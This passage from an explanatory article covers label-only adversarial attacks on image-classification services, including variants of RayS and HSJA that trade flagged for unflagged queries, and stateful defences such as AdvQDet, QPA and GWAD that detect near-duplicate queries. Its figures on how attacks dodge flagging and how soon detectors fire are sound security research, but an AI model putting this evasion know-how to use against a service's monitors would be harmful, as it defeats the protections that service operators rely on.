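Debenedetti and colleagues also designed attacks that make more unflagged queries to avoid flagged ones. Their version of RayS reduced flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. The trade was much worse in ℓ2, where their version of HSJA reduced flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. Given the HSJA figures above and Google's price, avoiding one flagged query this way costs roughly $1 to $5. They consider their ℓ2 versions worthwhile only if a flagged query costs about 1,000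 times as much as an unflagged one, or about $1.50 at the same price.

*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) introduces a framework that minimises total cost for any ratio between high-cost and low-cost queries. But reducing the number of flagged queries may not be enough. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred would be plenty to alert defenders.

### Detecting near-duplicate queries

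A service can also look for attacks among queries that it wouldn't flag individually. A label-only attack submits hundreds of slightly different versions of the same picture, which few ordinary users do. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that a service might treat many similar queries within a short time as fraud. Systems that keep a history of queries for this purpose are called stateful defences. The table summarises three recent ones, as Ali and colleagues describe them.

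| Detector | What it stores | What triggers an alarm | Queries before first detection | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQDet | A numerical summary of each image, and the label returned | A new image's summary is too similar to a stored one | 3 | Not reported |
| QPA | Graphs that link similar queries | A classifier judges a query suspicious from its graph | 17.8 on average (Square attack, ImageNet) | Reported as low |
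| GWAD | A bank of recent queries; 256 worked best | A classifier recognises an attack's pattern in the changes between consecutive queries | Needs enough queries to build up the pattern | Reported as low |

AdvQDet computes its summaries with a CLIP image encoder fine-tuned to give an image and its altered copies similar summaries. When a new query is too similar to an old one, the service returns the old query's label. An attacker who submits 100 perturbed copies of a boundary point could therefore get the same label 100 times and learn nothing about the normal vector.

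These detection times are short compared with the attacks' query budgets. After 18 queries, HSJA would still be in its first binary search. But the figure of 17.8 comes from an attack that uses the classifier's scores, so QPA may take more or fewer queries to detect a label-only attack.

Storage limits how long a service can keep a record of queries. AdvQDet needs about 95 GB for a million users with 100 queries each, or roughly one kilobyte per query. That is far less than the image would take, but the history keeps growing. QPA clears its graphs every 24 hours for this reason. Its developers calculate that an attacker would still need 333 days on average to complete an attack that would take minutes against an unmonitored service.

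False alarms are a practical problem because ordinary users also submit similar images, such as several photographs of the same scene. A service that received ten million images a day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would have 10,000 daily false alarms. With AdvQDet, a false alarm could also give an honest user the label of someone else's picture. Ali and colleagues dispute recent claims that such detectors provide complete protection.
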